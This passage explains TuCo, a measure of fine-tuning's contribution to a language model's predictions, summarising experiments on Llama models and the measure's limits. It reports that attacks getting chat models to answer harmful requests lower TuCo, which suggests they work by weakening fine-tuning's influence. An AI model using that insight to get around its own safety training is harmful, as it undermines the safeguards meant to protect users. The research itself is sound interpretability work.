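Both models end at 4 and make identical predictions, so both would assign the same surprisal to every text. TuCo is still 1/(3 + 1), or 0.25, because fine-tuning changed the first layer.

The two kinds of measure also diverge in real models. Nuti and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B prompts containing a series of questions, each answered "No", followed by one more harmless question. As they added examples, the difference between the base and chat models' final states shrank at first, while TuCo rose.

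To check that the fine-tuning part affects behaviour, the researchers made it larger or smaller while the model ran. Increasing it by 25% in Llama 2's 13B chat model raised the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. As expected, TuCo was also higher on chats than on web text. In eight of nine models, a randomly chosen chat had a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen web excerpt at least 89% of the time. Three kinds of attack that get chat models to answer harmful requests lowered TuCo, and it was generally lower still when the attack succeeded. This suggests such attacks work partly by weakening fine-tuning's influence.

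TuCo requires the weights of both models, so outsiders can compute it only for open-weight models. It covers a single prediction, so measuring a whole answer requires repeating the calculation at every token. It also adds up fine-tuning's effects across layers before taking absolute values, so it misses effects that cancel between layers.

A high value also doesn't mean that fine-tuning created the behaviour. If a chat model's layers doubled a refusal signal that the base model's layers already produce, the extra half would count as the fine-tuning part. A researcher could check this by comparing the direction of F on harmful requests with the base model's refusal direction. If they pointed the same way, fine-tuning would mostly be strengthening a signal the base model already had. The results for Llama 3.1 suggest that the two directions would often differ, although a better measurement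 of the base model's direction might change that.
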